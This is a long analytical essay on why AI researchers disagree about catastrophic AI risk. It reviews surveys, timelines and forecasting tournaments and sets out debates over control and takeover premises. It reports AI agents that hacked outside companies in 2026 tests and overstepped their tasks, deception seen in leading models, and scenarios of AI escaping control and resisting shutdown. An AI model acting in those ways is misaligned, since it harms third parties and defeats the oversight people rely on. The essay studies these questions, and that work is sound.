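If unfamiliarity makes people sceptical, reading about the risk should make them less so. Field tested this by randomly giving each respondent one of four short texts. In one, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, explained why AI might not do what people want. Another came from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mainly about other technologies. A third was a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents then rated the nine statements again.

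Of the 111 people, 87 continued after the reading. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Participants liked Russell's text best. Field suggests that the small shifts reflect robust worldviews and perhaps some defensiveness. But with about 22 people per text, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. If the texts annoyed the 24 people who dropped out, the results also leave out those who reacted worst.

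The result counts against only the strongest form of the familiarity argument, which predicts that a good introduction changes minds quickly. A few minutes of reading does not give someone knowledge of a field, and some respondents had presumably read similar texts before.

Their comments are better evidence that scientific standards play a part. Field asked what they found implausible or problematic about the reading, and one answered, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to naive extrapolation from a graph, saying that "anyone with a scientific brain" knows better. A third compared predictions based on the growth of computing power to those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. All three had read the argument and rejected its method. But Field published only some of the comments, so they don't show how common such objections were.

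### Does unfamiliarity cause scepticism?

Knowledge and concern may be correlated because reading about the risk makes people concerned, or because people who are already concerned read more about it. The same ambiguity affects the 2023 AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue gave a median of 9% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues said of a similar result that people may think a lot about a subject because it worries them. On the survey's general question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, both groups gave a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome.

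Field's correlation could also come largely from the safety researchers. They know the terms because of their work, and many of them probably chose that work because they were worried. All nine of their averages are exact sevenths (1.57 is 11 divided by 7, for instance), so that part of the results probably included only seven of them.

A rough calculation suggests that safety researchers could account for much of the correlation Field found, despite being a small group. They scored about 1.7 points lower than the others on whether risks are overstated. Suppose that they made up 8% of the sample and scored 2 points higher on knowledge of instrumental convergence, which Field measured from 0 to 4, and that everyone else's knowledge had no relation to their opinions. The correlation across the whole sample would still be about −0.16, roughly two-thirds of the one Field found. This assumes standard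 deviations of 1.19 for opinion, which Field reports, and 1.3 for knowledge, which is a guess. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show how much of it they produced.

Some of the association may remain after safety researchers are excluded. Only 15% of the people who knew scalable oversight well, or roughly 4 of 26, agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. If all seven safety researchers were among the 26 and none of them agreed, excluding them leaves 4 of 19, or about 21%, which is still about half the share among the others. With numbers this small, though, two or three different answers would change the result.

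People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Among Field's respondents, 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimization or had only heard the name. The term means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data, which many of them probably do regularly. Similarly, 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, but 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, which is part of what the term describes. Teaching the term to people who already have the idea may not change their estimate of the risk.

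In Field's results, the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could argue from this that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work. Anyone who finds that inference too quick has the same reason to question the claim that sceptics doubt the danger because they haven't read enough about it.

Evidence from outside Field's survey is mixed too. Gates's interviewees were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments if they already knew of AI safety or alignment, but Kestin and Soares found no such link in their audience before the Harvard talk. Knowledge alone also isn't enough to persuade people, since Bengio and Krueger both knew the main arguments before they became concerned.

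### Whether demanding evidence is a mistake

A sceptic can accept that scientific training made researchers doubtful and see this as a reason to trust their doubt, just as patients want a doctor who asks for a trial before believing in a new drug. AI researchers have watched confident predictions about their field fail, and an argument that nobody can test may survive for decades even if it is wrong. This standard also limits what can be concluded from impressive progress. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, writes that recent AI results "do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence". Conitzer, who is much more worried, says something similar about the evidence for recursive self-improvement.

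Krueger replies that no safe experiment can definitively show whether an AI system would kill everyone. He imagines a system with a 99% chance of making its owners phenomenally rich and a 1% chance of escaping their control and killing everyone, and he thinks many people would switch it on. If people switched on fifty such systems, one after another, there would be a 60% chance that nothing went wrong, so a good record would be poor evidence that the systems are safe.

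But sceptics can accept evidence short of a catastrophe. Conitzer noted in 2016 that people can make reasonable long-range predictions about asteroid strikes and global warming. Astronomers know that an asteroid could destroy a city without having seen it happen, because they can test their theory of orbits on harmless asteroids. No comparable theory exists for advanced AI, but researchers can test separate steps of the argument, such as whether models resist being shut down or pursue goals that nobody gave them. Sceptics who want evidence should become more concerned if the predicted behaviour appears in such tests, and researchers who are already concerned should become less so if it doesn't.

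Conitzer describes several new safety failures in leading models over the past two years and isn't sure that anyone clearly anticipated them. A concerned researcher can point out that the systems keep failing in unexpected ways, but a sceptic can answer that there is little reason to trust a theory's predictions of larger failures if it didn't predict these.

A lack of evidence supports the view that the risk is too speculative to estimate, but a researcher who thinks nobody can predict the effects of advanced AI has no good basis for calling the risk negligible. The field's intuitions are not a reliable substitute for evidence, since most researchers once dismissed the work that led to deep learning, the method behind today's AI. A sceptic can still decline to make the risk a priority, because people can imagine endless dangers that they can't rule out. Whether that is wise depends on whether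 clear warning signs would come early enough to act on, and researchers can't tell that from their scientific training alone.

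## The view that researchers disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive

Researchers disagree widely about how fast AI will improve, which partly determines whether warning signs will come early enough to act on. On this view, the split over catastrophic risk mostly reflects their timelines, meaning when they expect AI to match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Someone who expects such AI in three years and someone who expects it in fifty can accept the same argument that it might kill everyone. The first will want society to drop other things and deal with the danger. The second can reasonably answer that false information and discrimination are doing harm today, and that safety research will go better once people know what the machines are like.

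In Field's 2025 survey, 42% of researchers agreed that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about. But a long timeline alone doesn't justify that conclusion. If someone expects such a system in fifty years, and learning to control it takes forty, they should want the work to start soon.

### The date and the danger

Timing and danger are separate questions, though people often argue about them as one. Suppose three researchers each estimate how likely powerful AI is to arrive in a given period, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe soon after it arrives. Multiplying a researcher's two estimates gives that researcher's estimate of the risk for that period.

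| | Arrives within ten years | Arrives by 2100 | Catastrophe if it arrives | Risk over ten years | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80% | 90% | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| Ben | 5% | 90% | 10% | 0.5% | 9% |
| Clara | 80% | 90% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.45% |

Ada and Ben give the same estimate of the risk over the century, but Ada's estimate for the next ten years is sixteen times Ben's, and she might well sign a letter that Ben would call hysterical. Clara expects powerful AI as soon as Ada does but is confident that people can control it. Her estimate for the next decade is close to Ben's, so a survey that asked only about that decade would count Ben and Clara as the same kind of sceptic. If they learned that powerful AI was three years away, Ben would become about as worried as Ada, while Clara would hardly change her mind.

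The main question in the AI Impacts survey also separates timing from danger, because respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the combined forecast for when it would have a 50% chance of existing moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, but Grace and colleagues found that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% both times. The median could hide a small change, but researchers seem able to revise their timelines without revising their estimates of the danger. Timing also can't explain the whole disagreement, since respondents who all assumed that the machines would arrive still differed widely on the danger.

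Timing may still affect the danger indirectly. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked its panel of AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. If AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates for the same dates are 1%, 5% and 10%.

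The two sets of figures still differ by a factor of five in 2100, though they should have converged by then if faster progress only brought the same danger forward. In their written comments, the forecasters said that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some may also have taken slow progress as a sign that very powerful AI will never come.

These medians give a rough idea of how much disagreement timing could produce. Someone who accepts them all and considers only rapid and slow progress would estimate 9.2% for 2100 if 90% sure of rapid progress, and 2.8% if 90% sure of slow progress. That 6.4-point difference is much smaller than the gap between a researcher who says 0.1% and one who says 50%. Timing may matter more over longer periods, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that sceptical and concerned forecasters were about 20 points apart on existential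 catastrophe this century, but gave 30% and 40% respectively for a broader set of severe harms over a thousand years.

### What 25 researchers expected

Short timelines often rest on the idea that AI will take over AI research, so that human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, and asked them about this idea. Seven of the 25 had written papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight had taken part in relevant conference workshops, and ten were found through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

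Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is weak evidence of how common the worry is in the field, because the team looked for people who had thought about the subject, and 157 other invitees did not take part. The interviews are more useful for showing where people who take the idea seriously still disagree. Only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 doubted at some point that the improvements would build on one another in a runaway process.

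Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement of existing methods. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, a later account of the interviews, Field (2026) counts 12 of the 21 people who clearly addressed the question as expecting present trends to continue until AI can match human researchers.

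Some people did not fit the pattern. One professor described AI searching through an enormous number of design choices and saw no reason it could not do a doctoral student's work. A doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with a groundbreaking idea, partly because nobody can reliably recognise one in advance. The comparison between groups is also fragile, because a language model sorted the transcripts into categories and the groups had only seven and nine people. Classifying two or three people differently would change the result.

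The participants who had little concern about automated research were mostly academics, as one would expect if timing drives concern. But Field describes two independent disagreements among his interviewees, one about whether AI could improve itself past human level and the other about whether that would be good or bad. Some, like Clara, expected very powerful AI and were optimistic about it.

### Silicon Valley and academia

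Every participant from a frontier company reported that discussions about AI improving itself were regular and encouraged at work. One had been impressed that the company's leaders raised worries about this themselves. The subject came up much less in universities. A doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all, and a company researcher suspected that academics avoid it for fear of losing funding.

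One explanation for the gap is that company researchers know more, because they see models months before the public does. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that insiders also remember what the models could do two and four years earlier, and which objections from that time had proved false. If this is the main cause, insiders should make better predictions than outsiders.

Forecasters who expect fast progress have a mixed record. Elon Musk, who runs the frontier company xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which did not happen. Two others who expected fast progress did better in a public contest to forecast AI's development during 2025. Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in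 2026*. Neither worked at a frontier company at the time, though Kokotajlo had previously worked at OpenAI. Both did worst on a benchmark of AI research engineering, where they predicted faster progress than occurred. This error matters because forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on AI becoming good at AI research.

Company culture could produce the same gap without any private information. People whose colleagues expect rapid progress may come to expect it too, and their employers have to persuade investors of it. Academics have to persuade reviewers, who reward criticism. A professor in China told Field and colleagues that AI companies there are "very application oriented" and just want to make money, and that people in the country don't believe in an intelligence explosion. So working at an AI company evidently doesn't always lead people to expect one. But Chinese models trailed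 the best American ones, so their developers had also seen less of what advanced AI could do.

American companies also differ from one another. Far more signers of *Pacing the Frontier* worked at Anthropic than at Google, a much larger company. Staff at both can see unreleased frontier models, so access to information doesn't explain the difference well. But people may sign because they think the danger is large rather than near, so signatures don't reliably show how soon they expect powerful AI to arrive.

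The gap could also come from sorting, since participants said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the frontier companies. The four former company researchers had mixed views, which fits every explanation and so doesn't help to test this one. Someone who leaves a company no longer sees its newest models, is less exposed to its culture, and may have left because they never quite believed.

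The gap may also be narrower than the phrase "Silicon Valley and academia" suggests. In its first three surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons, or about 8%, showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at one of five leading companies, so the industry average could easily have hidden a difference confined to those companies.

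Sorting probably accounts for part of that narrower gap, since participants described it directly and it fits the lack of a wider difference between industry and academia. Better information could also explain this pattern. Asking new employees for their timelines on their first day and again a year later would show how much of the difference existed before they joined.

### A year of fast progress

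If timing is the main cause of the split, people like Ben should have become more concerned during 2026. METR measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. In April the best models could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed just over three hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert in a survey taken at the time predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

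The same survey repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Of all the experts and expert forecasters who answered twice, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The median expert still thought it would take until about 2050 for most of the panel to agree that artificial general intelligence exists.

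This doesn't refute the timing explanation, which says that concern follows what people expect, because these people's expectations had barely changed. The scale also measures AI's importance rather than its arrival date or its danger. But the answers show that people can watch a year of rapid progress without shortening their timelines much. METR (2025) had already noted that experts disagree about what measurements of AI's research ability imply. Someone who thinks the benchmarks miss the hard part of research can watch the scores rise without changing the date they expect.

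Individual researchers who have commented on both the timing and the danger of powerful AI provide a sharper test of the explanation. Hinton and Bengio support it most clearly, since both became much more concerned around the time they shortened their timelines. Field's view has also shifted, though he started out studying the subject and gives no dates. He writes that after the interviews he finds the case for concern "harder to dismiss than when I started".

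These cases are easy to find because the people in them spoke publicly, while a researcher who shortened their timeline and stayed calm has no reason to contact a reporter. Conitzer, who now finds researchers harder to sort into groups, has described some who expect powerful AI soon and seem calm. Sam Altman told reporters in July 2026 that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI development. Axios attributed the wider momentum for a slowdown to the summer's leaps in capabilities. But Altman and most of the other company figures who backed pacing were not known as sceptics, and people can support a slower pace without having raised their estimate of the risk.

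Some of Field's interviewees would make a better sample, because 22 of the 25 discussed in advance what evidence or milestones to look for. One wanted to see AI write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, and another wanted it to train a fairly large language model with very little help. Field writes that some of the milestones have since been reached. Asking the same people again for both their timelines and their risk estimates would show whether the two change together.

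### Testing agents on unpublished research

Newer evidence also supports sceptics about timing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

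They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, including literature reviews, repairs to broken computing environments, and hundreds of experiments, but their judgment was much worse. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, although it had 110 hours left. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

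The agents consulted AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the same faults. The agents added caveats instead of trying something else, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of the detection experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures, but that run used up its budget in just over two days.

Before the experiments, twelve of the coauthors predicted the outcome, with a median estimate of a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who described how the agents might fail expected them to get stuck on engineering errors they couldn't resolve. That didn't happen, so these nine had underestimated the agents' practical ability even though they study such systems professionally.

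The study is small, and its graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that a machine had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research. The results cover two models from the middle of 2026, and OpenAI's announcement about its research intern came a few weeks later. The announcement is compatible with the results, since an intern can do useful work while somebody else chooses the questions.

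Fifteen of the people Field interviewed in 2025 had made a similar distinction between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. A researcher with long timelines can point to the two rejections as evidence that AI still can't do the harder part. One with short timelines can reply that the agents already do the engineering, which takes up much of a researcher's week. Who is right depends on how much of the progress at frontier companies comes from open-ended research and how much from steadily improving a measurable score, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If measurable improvements are enough, AI could speed up its own development considerably even if it stayed poor at open-ended research.

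According to MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), Arvind Narayanan, a member of the core team, wrote that he doubts recursive self-improvement can arrive "simply by hill climbing at scale", but that he is "very open" to the limits on judgment and creativity shifting quickly. Such a shift would probably shorten his timeline. It might not make him more worried about catastrophe, because he could expect powerful AI sooner and still think that people will be able to control it.

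## The view that researchers disagree about the arguments themselves

Someone who expects powerful AI soon but isn't worried must doubt some later part of the argument for catastrophe. On this view, such doubts fully explain the split, without any appeal to researchers' salaries, pride or irritation. Both sides understand the argument but disagree about whether its premises are true, as scientists often do when evidence is limited.

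### Six premises

Concerned researchers give different versions of the argument, but those about losing control of AI mostly rely on something like these premises:

1. Companies will build AI that is far more capable than people at most intellectual work.
2. Some of these systems will act as agents, pursuing goals over long periods without step-by-step instructions.
3. Some of those goals will conflict with what people want, because developers can't reliably choose a system's goals or check what they are.
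4. Because of instrumental convergence, such a system will have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown.
5. People will fail to notice the problem or correct it in time.
6. The system will be able to gain enough power to kill everyone or take control for good.

People could also cause a catastrophe by misusing AI, but that takes a separate argument.

Moderate doubts about each premise can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose two people estimate how likely each of the six premises is if the ones before it are true. One gives each premise an 80% chance, which puts the risk at 26%. The other gives each a one-in-three chance, which puts the risk at 0.14%, nearly 200 times lower, without considering any premise absurd.

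Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades and remained under human control. They later wrote on their website of the same name that the word may have misled some readers about how predictable they think AI is, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. The AI Futures Project, whose team expects much faster progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, records a longer exchange from 2023, in which 11 sceptical and 11 concerned people argued under pseudonyms for eight weeks.

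### Whether AI will have goals of its own

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI called the "paperclip maximizer" has the sole goal of making paperclips and takes over the world's resources to make more. Narayanan and Kapoor think no organisation would give such a system that much power. In their view, if someone told a robot to fetch paperclips quickly and it robbed the shop, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with anything important.

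This is a good objection to the idea that AI will take instructions too literally, which has become less plausible now that language models usually grasp what people mean. But a system could understand its instructions and pursue something else, perhaps while behaving well in tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception. They regard this as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI to catch deception.

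More generally, the sceptics in the 2023 exchange saw no good reason to expect that an AI, which could have countless goals, would have one that involved killing everybody. "Gus" put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that some fellow sceptics would find even that high. "Blake" remarked that people kill cockroaches in their homes but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Others argued that violence and deception have serious drawbacks, and that AI trained on human writing would absorb human values.

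Concerned participants replied that an AI need not want people dead. It might use up the land and energy they depend on, or get rid of them because they could interfere. "Stella" added that even a limited goal can give a system reason to seek power, and that a system trained to imitate people may stop behaving like them in unfamiliar situations. The cockroach comparison doesn't really answer this. It shows that deliberate extermination is seldom worth the trouble, but the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents without anyone having to want it.

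Recent evidence supports the premise about agents better than the one about conflicting goals. AI agents now work for days without help, which makes it harder to defend the view, held by 37% of the experts in Field's survey, that AI will only ever be a tool. The agents that hacked real companies during tests in 2026 did things their developers didn't want, but an agent can badly overstep while carrying out an assigned task without having a lasting goal of its own.

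### Whether people can keep correcting it

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the danger into two steps, in which capable AI first gains power and then escapes control. In their view, people who fear superintelligence give up too easily on preventing the first step and rely on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining much power. Developers can restrict each system to the data and tools its task requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible, install automatic cut-offs, and use simpler, more reliable AI to supervise it.

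They expect companies to do much of this voluntarily, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, pulled ahead. Uber sold its self-driving unit, and Cruise was heading for closure after losing its licence. They concede that market forces worked much less well for social media, where it is hard to trace harm to a particular product.

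The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, but doubts that they would hold against something much smarter. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which may have superb computer security and still has to worry about whether its own staff are spies. It also disputes how cautiously people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital program for detecting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, and they consider such failures a major reason why institutions move slowly. The AI Futures Project answers that 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any hospital deciding to allow it. If so, the least careful users may determine how quickly AI is adopted.

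The hacking incidents count against Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that AI will prove itself in low-stakes settings first, since the tests harmed outsiders. The incidents also show that developers can fail to contain an AI system, which makes the premise about correction more plausible. But nobody permanently lost control of a model, so the incidents don't show that people would be unable to correct one afterwards.

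### Whether intelligence gives power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" is misleading because what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which it could be more intelligent than people who use it. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

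The AI Futures Project sees no reason why ability should stop at the human level. In 1980, for example, the best forecasters anyone knew of were professional pundits. Researchers later identified individuals who did better, and then found ways to combine forecasts that did better still. Intelligence is hard to define, but so is size, which can mean height, weight or volume, and a jumbo jet is still larger than a person.

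The AI Futures Project makes the stronger argument about limits, though being an excellent forecaster doesn't by itself give control over anything. The idea that people with AI can keep up with AI assumes that the AI helping them is on their side, which the premise about conflicting goals calls into question.

Sceptics in the 2023 exchange thought an AI would need much better robots to exterminate humanity, and that people in remote places would be very hard to kill. Concerned participants replied that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or work through computer systems. Stella, though concerned herself, suggested that if many AI systems had similar abilities but different interests, they might prevent any one of them from taking over.

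The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic said 1%, about ten times their estimate for a full existential catastrophe, while the median concerned participant said 32%.

Evidence since then is mixed. The hacks show that AI agents can gain access to other people's computers, which is one form of power. But the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested showed poor judgment, and taking over the world would presumably require good judgment for a long time. There is much less evidence that AI could overcome the physical obstacles.

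### Who has to prove what

In 2023, both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity, a species hundreds of thousands of years old, would die out within a century, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something much smarter than themselves.

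"Teshi", a concerned participant, traced the disagreement to how each side calculates the risk. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list the things that must go right for it to survive. With five such events, each as uncertain as a coin toss, the risk of extinction is about 3% if all five must go badly for humanity to die out, and about 97% if all five must go well for it to survive.

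Neither calculation is neutral, and setting out the argument as six premises favours the sceptics' way of counting. The premises also aren't independent. An AI that could do most intellectual work better than people would probably also be better at avoiding correction, so someone who accepts the early premises has some reason to raise their estimates for the later ones.

Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* debated the use of long theoretical arguments about AI risk. One suggested that concerned people rely on them because they have to explain why the future will differ from the past, whereas sceptics can point to the past. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This commenter thought that if the argument for concern failed to move people with excellent forecasting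 records, it was probably not good enough.

That would be more persuasive if the records covered similar questions. Most evidence on forecasting skill concerns political events less than two years away, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the matter. With nuclear war, by contrast, more observation would remove much less of the uncertainty. They also argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

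The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of the risk of nuclear war also depend on judgment, and that skilled forecasters have disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in one. It also points to early March 2020, when some people thought a pandemic was too speculative to worry about because there was not yet proof that the virus could spread as well outside China. It argues that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if one were certain of safety.

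This is right about uncertainty but somewhat unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't recommend doing nothing. They favour more research on risks, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help if their view turned out to be wrong. But they oppose restricting who may have powerful AI, partly because they think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

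Part of the dispute over the burden of proof is about politics. A researcher could put the risk at 5% and still think a government needs a stronger case before it bans anything. A concerned researcher can reply that companies building superintelligence impose a risk on everybody else, and that those people could also reasonably reject having it imposed on them.

### The persuasion tournament

The 2023 exchange grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was meant to get experts and forecasters to persuade one another. From June to October 2022, 169 participants estimated the chances of various catastrophes. According to Hadshar, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

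The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, though they often agreed about the near future. Both underestimated some near-term progress. For example, the experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

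Critics of the tournament suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before and had too little time to consider them alongside a dozen other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore organised a smaller project that covered only AI.

### Eight weeks of structured argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. This one ran through April and May 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published its results in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project and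 is close to effective altruism.

The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity. Both groups argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. In the calls they had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when an exchange became combative.

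They were estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics had little to do with this. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they lowered their estimates because governments and the public were responding more to AI.

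Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers mostly matched the arguments that side had given. But a commenter on the institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the idea that survival requires many things to go right. That idea is central to the dispute over the burden of proof.

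### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. Participants then estimated how likely the most promising ones were and how each would affect their view of the risk.

One of the questions whose answer would narrow the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. For a typical pair, whose estimates of catastrophic risk were 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would close the gap by about one point on average, or roughly 5% of the gap.

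Most of that narrowing would come from METR finding no such abilities by 2030, which would make concerned participants worry somewhat less. If METR did find them, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%, while the median concerned estimate would stay at 25%. The hacks of 2026 meet only part of the description, since they don't show that a model could copy itself and evade shutdown.

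AI can make seemingly dramatic progress without changing these estimates much. Participants considered whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, which it has now done in the ordinary sense of the words. The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group did (20% against 10%), and neither group expected it to change the risk much. Participants also disagreed about whether some events would signal more or less danger. If AI made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, ten of the 22 would see more danger and eight would see less.

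The 5% figure doesn't prove that evidence can't change participants' minds. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect a more than one-in-ten chance of later putting it at 1%, so small expected changes are partly due to arithmetic. Participants also considered one event at a time, and several surprises together might change their estimates much more.

The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and one of the most informative for the concerned group was whether prominent alignment researchers would become less worried. If at least three of five named researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Each group evidently trusted its own experts, but not the other group's, to recognise good evidence.

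### The next thousand years

The groups were closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked a broader question about a much longer period. It covered bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives.

| When one of these outcomes occurs | Sceptical group (median) | Concerned group (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
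| From 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in that time | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics' medians don't add up to 100%, which is possible with medians. But over the whole period the groups were only ten percentage points apart, much closer than they were on existential catastrophe this century.

The question adds milder outcomes to the original one and extends its deadline by centuries. Adding milder outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline reduces the ratio between the groups' estimates from about 170 to about five, though it slightly widens the gap in percentage points. Extending the deadline as well brings the estimates close by either measure. The sceptics therefore expected AI to cause serious trouble, but much later, and they doubted that it would destroy humanity.

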